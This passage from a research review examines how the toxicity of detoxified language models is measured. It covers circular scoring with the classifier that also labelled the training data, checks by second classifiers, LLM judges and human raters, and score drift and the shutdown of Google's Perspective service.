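Meng and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that a poor classifier may rely on superficial shortcuts, which the language model may also learn. But they also treat the classifiers as defining the goal, so their scores are good evidence of control but weaker evidence of reduced harm. They had two classifiers trained on different data and could have scored each model with the one that had not labelled its training text, but they report only scores from the classifier that had.

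The next degree of dependence is between two different models trained on the same human labels. The models make some different errors, for instance because one handles misspellings better. But both learn the raters' mistakes, and neither learns about abuse absent from the labeled comments. Detoxify and Perspective are probably closest to this case.

A scorer with different labels and a different definition is more independent, but its results are harder to interpret. The ToxiGen classifier might well flag implicit hate that Perspective misses, but it might not flag a rude remark about someone's cooking, which is toxic by Jigsaw's definition but isn't hate speech. If the two classifiers give different estimates of how much a model has improved, the cause may be an error in either of them or a real difference between what they measure.

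Even then, some dependence remains. Sarcasm is hard for every classifier, so even unrelated classifiers will tend to fail on it. Some classifiers also share a base model. The ToxiGen classifier that Meng and colleagues used and Detoxify's "unbiased" model are both fine-tuned from RoBERTa, a general language model, and may have inherited some of the same weaknesses from it.

### Tests on sentiment and topic

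The three main tagging studies each used a single classifier, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of controlled text generation, where a system must write text with a requested property, such as positive sentiment or a sports topic.

Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, re-tested 12 systems on shared prompts. For sentiment and for topic, they used three classifiers each and counted how often each classifier found the requested property in the text. These are some of the sentiment results, in per cent:

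| System | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 95.0 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 91.2 |
| Prior CTG | 92.8 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| DExperts | 50.5 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.4 |

GeDi wins according to DistilBERT and T5 but loses by 11 points according to DeBERTa. The two classifiers that agree were trained on the same set of film-review sentences, while DeBERTa was trained on Yelp reviews. Under a majority vote, the related pair would usually decide the result, and GeDi would move from third place to first. Lorandi and Belz rejected majority voting for this reason and averaged the scores. Averaging lessens the problem, but the related pair still supplies two-thirds of the average.

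DeBERTa may be wrong about GeDi. On a set of labelled reviews, DeBERTa had the lowest accuracy of the three classifiers, 86% against 90% and 95%, and a recall (sensitivity) of only 73%. GeDi's low score could therefore come partly from DeBERTa's misses, and the study has no human ratings to check this against.

Classifiers trained on the same data can also disagree. All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, a collection of news summaries, and their accuracies on labelled news were within about one point of each other. Yet they gave the PPLM system scores of 69%, 66% and 82%. DeBERTa ranked it above Prior CTG, while the other two put it 18 to 20 points below. Classifiers that are almost equally accurate on ordinary text can differ widely on generated text, so validating them on ordinary text doesn't show which one to trust.

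Lorandi and Belz also compared eight of their results with those in the original papers and found five lower and three higher. The largest drop was for DExperts, from 95.4% to 50.5%, about what guessing would achieve. A change of classifier can't easily explain that drop, since it appears with all three classifiers. The comparison shows that published control scores can change substantially when retested. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the choice of scorer, because the new tests also differed from the originals in other ways.

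### When a second judge agrees but the effect shrinks

A second study by the same researchers comes closer to measuring the effect of shared labels. In *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) trained small add-on modules, called adapters, to make a language model write about a requested topic. They trained one adapter on AG News and another on DBPedia, a set of short encyclopaedic descriptions. The three classifiers that scored the output had all been trained on AG News, which could favour the first adapter.

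To test for this bias, the researchers had a general-purpose language model, Command R+, classify the same kinds of output. Across the systems they tested, its scores correlated with the original scores at 0.92 to 0.96, and largely the same systems performed best. They concluded that the classifiers' training had not significantly distorted their findings.

That conclusion is reasonable for the ranking, but it doesn't hold for the size of the effects. The next table gives the AG News adapter's lead in percentage points, calculated from the paper's average scores on prompts from the two training datasets:

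| Language model | Lead over no adapter, AG News classifiers | Lead over no adapter, Command R+ | Lead over DBPedia adapter, AG News classifiers | Lead over DBPedia adapter, Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6 | 11.3 | 15.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6 | 22.8 | 21.5 | 16.2 |

Every lead shrinks under the second classifier, and for Llama 3 8B the leads shrink by more than half. The correlation between the two classifiers' scores can't show this, because it measures whether the scores rise and fall together, not how large the gaps between them are. If the gaps between one classifier's scores were always exactly half as large as the gaps between the other's, the correlation would still be 1.0.

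One would expect this pattern if classifiers that share labels with an adapter's training data exaggerate its success. Alternatively, Command R+ may simply be more lenient. It gave the AG News adapters about the same scores as the classifiers did, but it scored the unmodified models 10 to 15 points higher. Only texts with trustworthy topic labels could show which scores were right for the unmodified models. In either case, a high correlation between two classifiers does not show that a toxicity study's thirteenfold or 60% reduction would hold with a different scorer.

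Lorandi and Belz, who compared 12 systems, also cite earlier work finding that automatic measures of generated text often correlate better with each other than with human judgement. Adding more automatic scorers can therefore make a result look more reliable without making it agree better with human readers.

### Misleading scores on garbled text

A second classifier can fail even when its errors are unrelated to the first one's. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) studied language models steered by a concept code, a short list of numbers that represents properties such as sentiment and tense. One way to choose the code is to adjust it until the model's internal classifiers predict the requested properties. The classifiers did predict those properties from the resulting codes, but the text was mostly repetitive or off-topic.

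An external classifier revealed the failure. On restaurant reviews with four requested properties, it found the right values 41% to 47% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with about 42.5% for random guessing. Here the second classifier broke the circle because it judged the finished text and had no part in choosing the code.

But the same external classifier gave a misleading result on another test, in which every text was supposed to be a negative review of an American restaurant, written in a male style and in the present tense. Output from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model was so garbled that its perplexity averaged 1,181, about 27 times that of text from a working method, yet the classifier gave it 64%. For such text, the classifier tended to output "negative", "male" and "present", which happened to match three of the four requested values. It labeled 100% of the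 texts as male in style but only 5% as reviews of an American restaurant.

Toxicity tests resemble this second test because their target value is always the same, "not toxic". Most comments are harmless, and a toxicity classifier will probably label a meaningless string harmless too. Perspective's low score for blank spaces in Talas and Hutchings' tests is consistent with this. A model that lost the ability to write coherent English could therefore pass two unrelated toxicity classifiers.

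This is a small risk for the tagged models described here, since Korbak and colleagues found that tagging barely affected language ability. The risk is greater for methods that optimise hard against a classifier. Checking fluency separately guards against it. Bing and Shao did this by measuring perplexity and having Claude Opus 4.7, a large language model from Anthropic, rate 20 texts from each method. Claude judged none of the texts from the failed method to be fluent reviews.

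### Language models as judges

Large language models are attractive as second toxicity scorers because they can follow a written definition and take context into account. A researcher could tell one to count veiled insults, excuse quoted abuse, and read the prompt together with the continuation. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which are language models built to check text against a safety policy, also receive their definition in a prompt.

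The compute needed to run large models is no longer a good reason to avoid them for scoring. The samples in Korbak and colleagues' main test came to about half a million tokens at most, less than a six-thousandth of the text they had to tag. A study could tag with a small, fast classifier and score with a much larger model.

However, a language model used as a judge isn't automatically independent of Perspective or Detoxify. Jigsaw's labelled comments have been public for years, and the judge may have been trained on them. If the prompt repeats Jigsaw's definition, the judge's scores will also share that definition's limits, such as its focus on whether a comment would make people leave a discussion. The judge may still detect coded language that the older classifiers miss, because it has learned much more about the world.

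Dependence can also come from the training data of the model under test. Preference leakage is researchers' term for a judge's tendency to favour a model that learned from data produced by the judge or a closely related model. In tagged pretraining, this could happen if a developer used a language model to label examples for the tagger, or to rewrite some of the training text, and then used the same model to judge the output. The output would reflect the judge's own standard of toxicity or its style. Choosing a judge from another company reduces this risk, although models from different companies learn from much of the same web text.

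False alarms matter for these judges too. In the running example, the true toxic rate after tagging is 1.06%, so a judge that wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless text would produce about as many false alarms as correct flags. A guard model designed to block anything doubtful may therefore be a poor choice for measuring how rare toxicity has become.

Hartmann and colleagues assess guard models by their design, without testing them. They see an advantage in stating the definition of toxicity openly, but point out that whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition, and that researchers seldom keep track of prompt versions. They ask anyone who uses a language model as a toxicity judge to publish its settings and system prompt. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise openly downloadable classifiers with calibrated scores.

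## What do human raters find?

Human raters mostly confirm that detoxified models write less toxic text, but they tend to find a smaller improvement than the classifier's scores indicate. The studies below used filtering, fine-tuning or steering rather than tagged pretraining, so they are only indirect evidence about tagged models.

### Raters and filtered training data

Welbl and colleagues ran the most detailed check on filtering. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on web text filtered with Perspective. In some settings, they also filtered the output. The model generated up to four continuations, and a separate classifier accepted the first one it scored below 0.01. If none qualified, it accepted the one with the lowest score.

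They built this second classifier on BERT, an older Google language model, to avoid using the same classifier for labeling and scoring. But they trained it on Civil Comments, one of the Jigsaw datasets used to train Detoxify, so the two classifiers were only partly independent.

For each setting, the researchers prepared 300 samples, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each one. The samples were at most 100 tokens long and ended with a complete sentence, which avoided the word fragments that can trigger a classifier. Raters saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity. The instructions included the example "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses", where the model's continuation, "in nice houses", is toxic only because of what precedes it.

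Agreement between raters was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for the ordinary model's text.

Across the methods, the average toxicity rating from humans largely fell along with the average Perspective score. Filtering therefore made the text less toxic to people, even though Perspective was used both to select the training data and to score the results.

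### False alarms after strong detoxification

Raters and Perspective disagreed more about the highest-scoring texts. Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong detoxification, raters judged most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The share of false alarms grew as the researchers strengthened or combined the detoxification methods. For the most heavily detoxified model, this result rests on very little text, since only three of its samples scored 0.75 or more, counting prompt and continuation together.

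When toxicity becomes rarer, some increase in the share of flags that are false alarms is unavoidable. In the running example, the classifier flags 59 of 1,000 ordinary texts, and 40 of those (68%) are toxic. If a method unconnected with the classifier lowered the true toxic rate to 1%, the classifier would flag eight toxic texts and about 20 harmless ones per 1,000. Only 29% of its flags would then be correct, even though it would be as accurate as before on both toxic and harmless texts.

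This finding shows that lowering the automatic scores further may not make the text any less toxic to people, and Welbl and colleagues doubted that it would. With all the methods combined, toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts had already fallen from 0.44 to 0.01. The finding doesn't show that the scores exaggerated success, because false alarms make a model look more toxic than it is.

Many of the remaining flags involved identity terms. Among the ordinary model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, the share among flagged continuations was 30.2%. The share of flagged continuations containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7% between the two models. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic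 and 34% unclear. An identity term in a flagged continuation therefore suggests a problem with the classifier but doesn't prove that the particular flag is wrong.

The study also reports how well each classifier's scores matched the human ratings text by text. These are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings:

| Model | Perspective | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.49 | 0.59 |
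| Training data filtered with Perspective at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Outputs filtered with BERT | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.49 | 0.60 |

In the second row, Perspective had chosen the training text, and its agreement with people dropped much more than BERT's did, as one would expect from circular evaluation. The third row goes against that explanation, because BERT had filtered those outputs and its agreement held up, while Perspective's fell. With about 300 texts per setting, differences of around 0.1 could be chance. Correlations also tend to fall when nearly all the texts are harmless, because there is less real variation for a classifier to detect. Circularity may have contributed to Perspective's decline, but these results aren't enough to establish that.

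### Groups and dialects

Welbl and colleagues also measured how filtering affected the models' loss on text about different groups. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and it is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The ordinary model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on the sentences about women.

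Among ethnic groups, filtering raised loss the most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the ordinary model had predicted best. It also raised loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, in line with what Xu and colleagues found for other methods.

Small gaps in loss or perplexity can hide a large bias. Welbl and colleagues show that an output filter that accepts at least a share ε of the model's texts can raise the loss per token by at most −(ln ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens.

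On dialect, human raters and Perspective disagreed. The researchers gave the models tweets in each dialect as prompts and scored the continuations:

| Model | Measure | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary | Average human toxicity | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | 0.22 | 0.14 |
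| Filtered at 0.05 | Average human toxicity | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective scored the continuations of African-American English prompts as more toxic for both models, but the raters found no clear difference. Since Perspective also gives higher scores to tweets in that dialect, the gap in its scores may well come from false positives. The human check is too small to settle this, because with 100 samples per cell and standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, it could have missed a real difference of several points. The Perspective figures also depend on the worst of several continuations, while the human figures are averages over all of them.

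### Quark's fifteenfold reduction

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) is the closest of these methods to tagged pretraining, though it uses tags to fine-tune a finished model. The researchers had GPT-2 Large continue 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They scored the continuations with Perspective, sorted them by score into five equal groups, and gave each group a tag. They then trained the model on the tagged text, with a penalty for moving too far from the original GPT-2. The model wrote new continuations under the least toxic group's tag, and the cycle repeated.

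Perspective also supplied the final scores, so the evaluation was circular. The repeated rounds probably exploited Perspective's errors more than a single pass of tagging would.

The human evaluation used 100 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers compared two continuations from Quark with two from each competing method, and three raters judged each pair. The next table gives the results on RealToxicityPrompts. Quark's toxicity probability was 0.035.

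| Rival | Rival's toxicity probability | Pairs where Quark was less toxic | Pairs where Quark was more toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 21% | 7% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 12% | 12% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14% | 10% |
| PPO | 0.044 | 12% | 12% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method, and the researchers also used Perspective as its reward. DAPT here means further training on the 2% of documents that Perspective scored lowest.

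Where raters had a preference, they found Quark less toxic than GPT-2 by three to one. But they split evenly between Quark and DAPT, although DAPT's toxicity probability was ten times Quark's. They also split evenly between Quark and PPO, whose automatic scores were nearly the same. The paper's text describes raters as finding Quark less toxic than all its rivals, but its table shows these two ties. On a separate set of story-writing prompts, raters did prefer Quark to DAPT, by 16% to 10%.

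It would be wrong to conclude from the tie that Quark's advantage over DAPT was an illusion, because the two evaluations measured different things. Toxicity probability counts a prompt if any of 25 continuations scores at least 0.5, while raters saw continuations picked at random. If all prompts were equally risky, a toxicity probability of 0.520 would mean that 2.9% of GPT-2's individual continuations scored that high. The figure would be 1.8% for DAPT and 0.14% for Quark. (Prompts differ in risk, so the real rates are probably higher.)

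With about 200 pairs per rival, raters would have seen only about four DAPT continuations that Perspective classified as toxic. Even a tenfold difference in how often such rare text appears could hardly show up in their answers, and chance alone could move each margin by about seven percentage points. Raters had no preference in roughly three-quarters of the pairs. In the rest, they must usually have been comparing texts that Perspective scored below 0.5.

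Another weakness of the automatic comparison is that it combines Perspective scores from different dates. Lu and colleagues copied the scores for GPT-2, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), but scored Quark between January and May 2022. If Perspective changed in the meantime, the change would look like a difference between the models.

The DExperts paper has a similar mismatch between automatic and human results. Its method steers a model as it writes, raising the probability of words favoured by a model trained on harmless comments and lowering that of words favoured by a model trained on toxic ones. The comments and their labels came from a Jigsaw competition. Toxicity probability, as measured by Perspective, fell from 0.520 to 0.128, but raters called DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they called it more toxic.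 Quark's margin over GPT-2 was similar, at 14 points, even though by Perspective's measure Quark reduced toxicity fifteenfold and DExperts fourfold.

### The 0.97 correlation

The correlation with human ratings that Prabhumoye and colleagues cited in support of Perspective comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied fine-tuning.

The comparison covered 19 models with between 126 million and 530 billion parameters. Five were unmodified, and the other 14 depended on text selected using Perspective scores. Some had been fine-tuned on low-scoring web documents, others on low-scoring text they had generated themselves, and two used a version of DExperts, with or without that fine-tuning.

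Each model wrote 25 continuations of 300 prompts. For each prompt, Perspective picked the continuation it considered most toxic, and five crowd workers rated that one. This produced 5,700 rated texts. The researchers then averaged the scores for each model, and the correlation of 0.9661 is between the 19 pairs of averages. These are the pairs for five models with 1.3 billion parameters, with the percentage falls calculated from them:

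| Model | Perspective average | Human average | Fall by Perspective | Fall by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.57 | 0.44 | | |
| Trained on selected web text | 0.47 | 0.38 | 18% | 14% |
| Trained on selected self-written text | 0.43 | 0.36 | 25% | 18% |
| DExperts | 0.31 | 0.28 | 46% | 36% |
| Self-written text and DExperts | 0.27 | 0.25 | 53% | 43% |

Raters confirmed every improvement and put the models in the same order as Perspective did. But the percentage falls in Perspective's scores were about a fifth to a third larger than those in the raters' scores. Across all 19 models, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.59, so a drop of 0.10 in the average Perspective score went with a drop of about 0.06 in the average human score. As with the topic classifiers, the correlation can be high even when the sizes of the effects differ this much.

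The shallower slope could arise even if the detoxified models had not learned to write abuse that Perspective misses. Some raters may call harmless text toxic at the same rate whichever model wrote it, which would shrink every improvement they report. Picking the highest of 25 Perspective scores also favours texts that Perspective overrates, which could inflate its averages more for some models than for others.

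A high correlation between averages is also weak evidence that Perspective scores single texts accurately, because random errors mostly cancel out when a model's score is averaged over 300 texts. For single texts, Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 on GPT-2's output and 0.83 on web documents. In Welbl's study, the correlation was 0.49 for the ordinary model. A correlation of 0.65 means that Perspective's scores account for only 42% of the variation in the human ratings.

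This matters for tagging as well as scoring, because a tagger classifies texts one at a time. The same classifier can therefore assign many wrong tags and still rank trained models well.

An average over many texts is the right thing to examine when justifying comparisons between models, like those Prabhumoye and colleagues made. The correlation also holds among models connected to the scorer. For the 14 models that depended on Perspective's selections, the correlation calculated from the published averages is still 0.96. It drops to 0.85 without the two that used DExperts, partly because the remaining 12 have such similar scores.

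None of the 19 models had trained on tags, so none had learned to write specifically the kind of text that Perspective would pass. If a tagged model wrote unusually many insults that Perspective missed, its average human rating would be well above the line. The results for these 19 models can't rule that out.

The other gap is that raters saw only the continuation that Perspective had scored highest of the 25. If one of the other 24 contained a veiled insult that Perspective scored at 0.05, no rater would have read it. The human averages therefore test whether Perspective's high scores are deserved, but provide little evidence about its low ones.

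### Checks from 2026

More recent human checks also give mixed results, and they too concern methods other than tagged pretraining.

*CausalDetox* (2026) steers a finished model by adjusting some of its attention heads, the parts that combine information from different words. Two raters, who did not know which method had produced each text, judged 60 generations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their average toxicity score fell from 0.240 to 0.184 (23%), while Detoxify's average over the paper's three datasets fell by 26%. The paper takes this as confirmation that the improvement is genuine, but a fall of 0.056 across 60 texts amounts to about three texts, so the check can support the direction of the change but not its size.

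In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026), human raters found a larger improvement than the automatic classifier did. Two people labelled the output of Qwen2-7B, an open-weight model, before and after knowledge editing, which changes selected weights in an already trained model. On English text, they counted 88 unsafe responses before editing and 3 after, while the researchers' safety classifier counted 84 and 7. The classifier and the people agreed on at least 95% of responses in every setting. A plainly unsafe answer may be easier to recognise than a toxic remark, so this level of agreement might not carry over to toxicity scores.

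An evaluator can also match people's overall preference while missing the cases where that preference changes. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 offensive sentences in two ways. One prompt marked the harmful words and asked the model to change only those, and the other let it rewrite the whole sentence. All 31 raters compared all 60 pairs. They favoured the free rewrite for 39 sentences and the narrow one for 15, and had no clear preference for the other six.

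That preference came almost entirely from the 30 sentences that Park classed as milder, where the free rewrite won by 26 to 1. On the stronger sentences, the narrow rewrite was slightly ahead, by 14 to 13. Two OpenAI models used as judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also preferred the free rewrite overall, but showed no such difference between the two groups. Park assigned the groups without independent validation, so they are not a general scale of severity.

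When raters chose the free rewrite, their most common reason (36% of cases) was that the narrow one had left too much harm in place. Changing the offensive words had not removed the hostile message, and a classifier that relies on those words could easily miss it. However, Perspective scores fell more on average for the free rewrites (0.53) than for the narrow ones (0.42), though Park scored only half of the 60 sentences with it.

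### The limits of human ratings

Human raters are not fully independent of Perspective if they receive its instructions. Welbl and colleagues adapted Perspective's guidelines for their raters, and Wang and colleagues adapted Welbl's version. Lu and colleagues asked which text was less "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable", which is most of Jigsaw's definition. These ratings can show that a classifier applies the definition badly, but not that the definition leaves out something people care about, such as a polite argument for denying a group its rights.

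The instructions also leave difficult cases open. Welbl and colleagues list several that confused their raters, including sarcasm, neutral reporting of crimes, quotations of abuse, discriminatory political opinions and rudeness towards Nazis. They chose to treat reclaimed slurs in generated text as unsafe, for the same reason Rauh and colleagues give. A rater who follows that policy will confirm some flags that would be false alarms if a person had written the text.

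Missed abuse is much harder to find than false alarms because it is scattered among the many texts with low scores, whereas raters can find false alarms by reading the few with high scores. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues included low-scoring texts, but they oversampled high-scoring ones and corrected for this with weights. About 105 of the 300 samples in each setting came from the lowest quarter of the Perspective scale. In the running example, 1.06% of the text that the tagger passes is toxic, so 105 such texts would contain about one missed case.

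Raters also can't see what a model has stopped writing. The strictest filter in Welbl's study raised the model's loss to about that of an ordinary model less than a third the size. Yet raters found almost no change in how comprehensible, grammatical or consistent the text was, with no difference larger than 4%. A model that avoided a whole dialect could receive equally good ratings, since every text it produced might be clear and polite.

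Human ratings also depend on who the raters are. Wang and colleagues recruited crowd workers from the United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, without selecting for any other background. *XDecideBench* (2026) compares ratings across locales in RTP-LX, a multilingual dataset in which three people from each locale rated matching items. On a five-level toxicity scale, ratings from 37 locales matched the English rating for 45.7% of items and differed by at least two levels for 16.7%. Agreement ranged from 23% for Slovak to 58% for Brazilian Portuguese. Some of this variation may come from translation, and exact matches are harder to reach on a scale with more levels. Raters in the non-English locales also tended to give lower toxicity ratings, so a model might look less toxic simply because people elsewhere had rated it.

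Finally, 62% of raters in Welbl's study said at some point that the task affected their well-being more negatively than similar work without toxic text. The researchers let raters opt out and capped the share of samples that Perspective scored above 0.5 at 30%. Wang and colleagues set a similar limit for each batch. These limits protect raters only from abuse that Perspective detects.

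## What happens when the scoring service changes or closes?

Perspective's scores for the same text have changed over the years, and the service will stop scoring text after 31 December 2026. Changes in the service can be mistaken for changes in a model, and its closure will make some published results impossible to check.

### Why the scores change

Perspective is a hosted classifier. Users send text to Google's servers and receive scores, but never have a copy of the model. Jigsaw can therefore replace the model at any time, and it has good reasons to, such as reducing false alarms over identity terms or keeping up with new slurs. Each replacement can cause drift, a change over time in the scores a service gives to the same text.

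Drift is manageable if a service numbers its versions and keeps the old ones available. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, point out that Perspective's users can't request an earlier version. Jigsaw announces updates through a mailing group, but it told members that it couldn't notify them of every update and that scores might change without notice.

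Google Cloud gave fuller notice when it changed its image-analysis service in October 2021. It warned in its *Service announcements* that a new text-recognition model would change the distribution of confidence scores, and it gave users 90 days to test the model.

### What rescoring found

Pozzobon and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Cohere, measured the drift by sending old texts to Perspective again. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores date from before September 2020:

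| | Published | Rescored |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% according to the paper's counts, although its text gives 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

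The largest score changes look like corrections. In their preprint, Pozzobon and colleagues list the ten prompts whose scores changed most in each direction. One that mentions Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, presumably because the older version had scored the club's name as toxic. A question about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The prompts whose scores rose most contain crude compound swear words, and one rose from 0.11 to 0.89.

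These extreme cases don't show whether the other changes were also improvements. Many of the prompts that stopped counting as toxic contain words such as "black", "white" and "sex". The newer version may have raised fewer false alarms about them or missed more abuse, and the paper reports no human ratings that could show which happened.

The way Gehman and colleagues built the dataset probably exaggerates the drift. They chose sentences by their scores at the time, and because high scores are rare on the web, the upper quarters of the scale would have included many sentences that the old version overrated. Any later version with somewhat different errors would score many of those sentences lower, even if it flagged just as much ordinary web text.

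That can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell for text that nobody had selected by its score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old continuations from GPT-3 and four other models, the toxicity figures fell for both toxic and non-toxic prompts.

In April 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford benchmark that keeps adding new models. HELM had scored each model when it was added and had not updated the scores since. Although the benchmark was only about six months old, rescoring the outputs for toxic prompts changed the toxic fraction, the share of generated texts that Perspective classifies as toxic, for 13 models. As a result, 24 models changed rank. Expected maximum toxicity changed for 18 models, and 21 changed rank on that measure.

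Most of these changes were small. The largest was for OpenAI's text-curie-001, whose toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090, moving it from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its value stayed at 0.101. The models' scores were so close that small changes in a few of them rearranged the lower half of the table. The least toxic models, many of them Cohere's, stayed near the top.

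Drift had a larger effect on UDDIA, a detoxification method that adjusts a language model's word probabilities as it generates text. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within a few months of publication, although the scored text had not changed. This 29% drop is slightly larger than the 25% drop Wang and colleagues achieved by training a model on selected text from its own output. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain UDDIA's drop.

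### Copied scores

Researchers who propose a new method often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers, as Lu and colleagues did for Quark. This saves work, but if Perspective now gives the same text lower scores than it did then, the new method will look better against the older ones than it should.

Suppose Perspective gave an ordinary model a toxic rate of 6% in 2021 and would give the same text 4% today. A new method scores 1% today. A paper that copies the old figure reports a sixfold improvement:

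6% / 1% = (6% / 4%) × (4% / 1%) = 1.5 × 4

The factor of 1.5 comes from the service and the factor of 4 from the method. To separate them, the researchers need the old model's text so they can score it again today. If Perspective had become stricter instead, copying the old score would have understated the improvement.

Drift affects some kinds of text more than others, so dividing every method's score by the same correction factor doesn't work. In the paper that introduced UDDIA, the scores for competing methods were copied from the DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the competing methods than it had on publication, while DAPT looked less toxic.

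Studies that run every model themselves can still copy old scores in a less obvious way. Most researchers still use the 2020 scores to sort RealToxicityPrompts into toxic and non-toxic prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues call it incorrect to combine those labels with new scores for the continuations, because the two come from conflicting versions of Perspective. They found that this combination makes models look less toxic than they would if the prompts were rescored too.

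Relabelling the prompts can raise the toxicity figures for both groups without changing any continuation. The prompts that move from the toxic group to the non-toxic group are the mildest in the first but harsher than most in the second, so moving them raises both averages. Rescoring the continuations of one HELM model, Aleph Alpha's luminous-base, changed nothing, so the change in its figures comes from relabelling alone. Its expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.181 to 0.204 on toxic prompts and from 0.111 to 0.116 on non-toxic ones.

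Even scores from the same version of the service can be incompatible. Perspective can return one score for a whole text and separate scores for sections of it. According to the preprint, HELM used the score for the first section, whereas Gehman and colleagues used the whole-text score. HELM also generated five continuations per prompt instead of 25. Its figures were therefore not comparable with those in most other papers even before any drift.

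Pozzobon and colleagues make these recommendations:

- Companies that run a scoring service should number their models and tell users about every update.
- Researchers should publish their models' outputs, the scores, the code and the date of scoring.
- Anyone comparing a new method with an older one should rescore the older method's outputs, and should assume that scores are out of date if the outputs are unavailable.
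- Benchmarks that keep adding models should rescore a fixed control set of texts each time. If its scores have changed, they should rescore every earlier model, and mark or remove any that they can't rescore.

The control set has to resemble the outputs under test. The same change in Perspective affected the scores of UDDIA and DAPT differently, so a control set of ordinary web text might show little drift even while the scores of detoxified text were changing.

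### When the tagger and scorer are different versions

In a tagging study, one version of Perspective may tag the training text and a later one may score the model. The evaluation can still be circular, because the two versions have the same owner and definition of toxicity, and probably much of the same training data, even though the newer version can detect abuse that the older one missed.

The rescored prompts suggest that a newer version may flag little that the older one passed. Of the 77,272 prompts that the 2020 version passed, the 2023 version flagged only 232, or 0.3%. In the running example, an independent scorer flagged 2.8% of the text that the tagger had passed. The 2020 version had already flagged about 98% of the prompts that the 2023 version flagged. A model that perfectly followed tags from the 2020 version would therefore probably have scored close to zero on the 2023 version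 as well, if its outputs resembled these prompts.

This comparison is rough because the prompts are half-sentences from an unusual sample, and a more lenient version will flag fewer new cases for that reason alone. The low figure could also mean that the old version had missed little abuse in these prompts. Finding out how many misses the two versions share would require human labels for the prompts that passed.

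Drift and circularity can both inflate the same result. In the example with copied scores, removing the factor of 1.5 due to drift in the service leaves a fourfold improvement. If the scorer is a later version of the tagger, that figure can still overstate the real improvement, because both versions may overlook the same abuse. Rescoring every model on the same day corrects for drift but not for circularity.

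Drift is fairly unlikely to affect the main comparisons in the two studies that used Perspective tags. Gehman and colleagues and the NVIDIA team each scored their own ordinary and tagged models, so drift would matter only if the service changed during a study's scoring. Comparing raw toxicity figures between the two studies is riskier because the scores are about two years apart.

Drift can also change what a tag means. The NVIDIA team could give the non-toxic tag to samples scoring below 0.1. The average score of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts fell by 0.10 between 2020 and 2023, so the same cut-off could select quite different text in those two years. If a developer tagged part of a corpus before such a change and the rest after, the model would learn a mixture of two definitions.

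### A fixed classifier with the same blind spots

Detoxify doesn't have this problem, because anyone can download it and keep a copy. The same weights will give the same text practically the same score in ten years. Researchers do need to record which weights they used, since Unitary's 2021 update changed the "unbiased" model without changing its name.

Anyone who uses a fixed copy of Detoxify to rescore the samples from Korbak and colleagues should find the same thirteenfold difference they reported. But the evaluation is still circular, and rescoring would reproduce any part of the difference that comes from abuse Detoxify misses.

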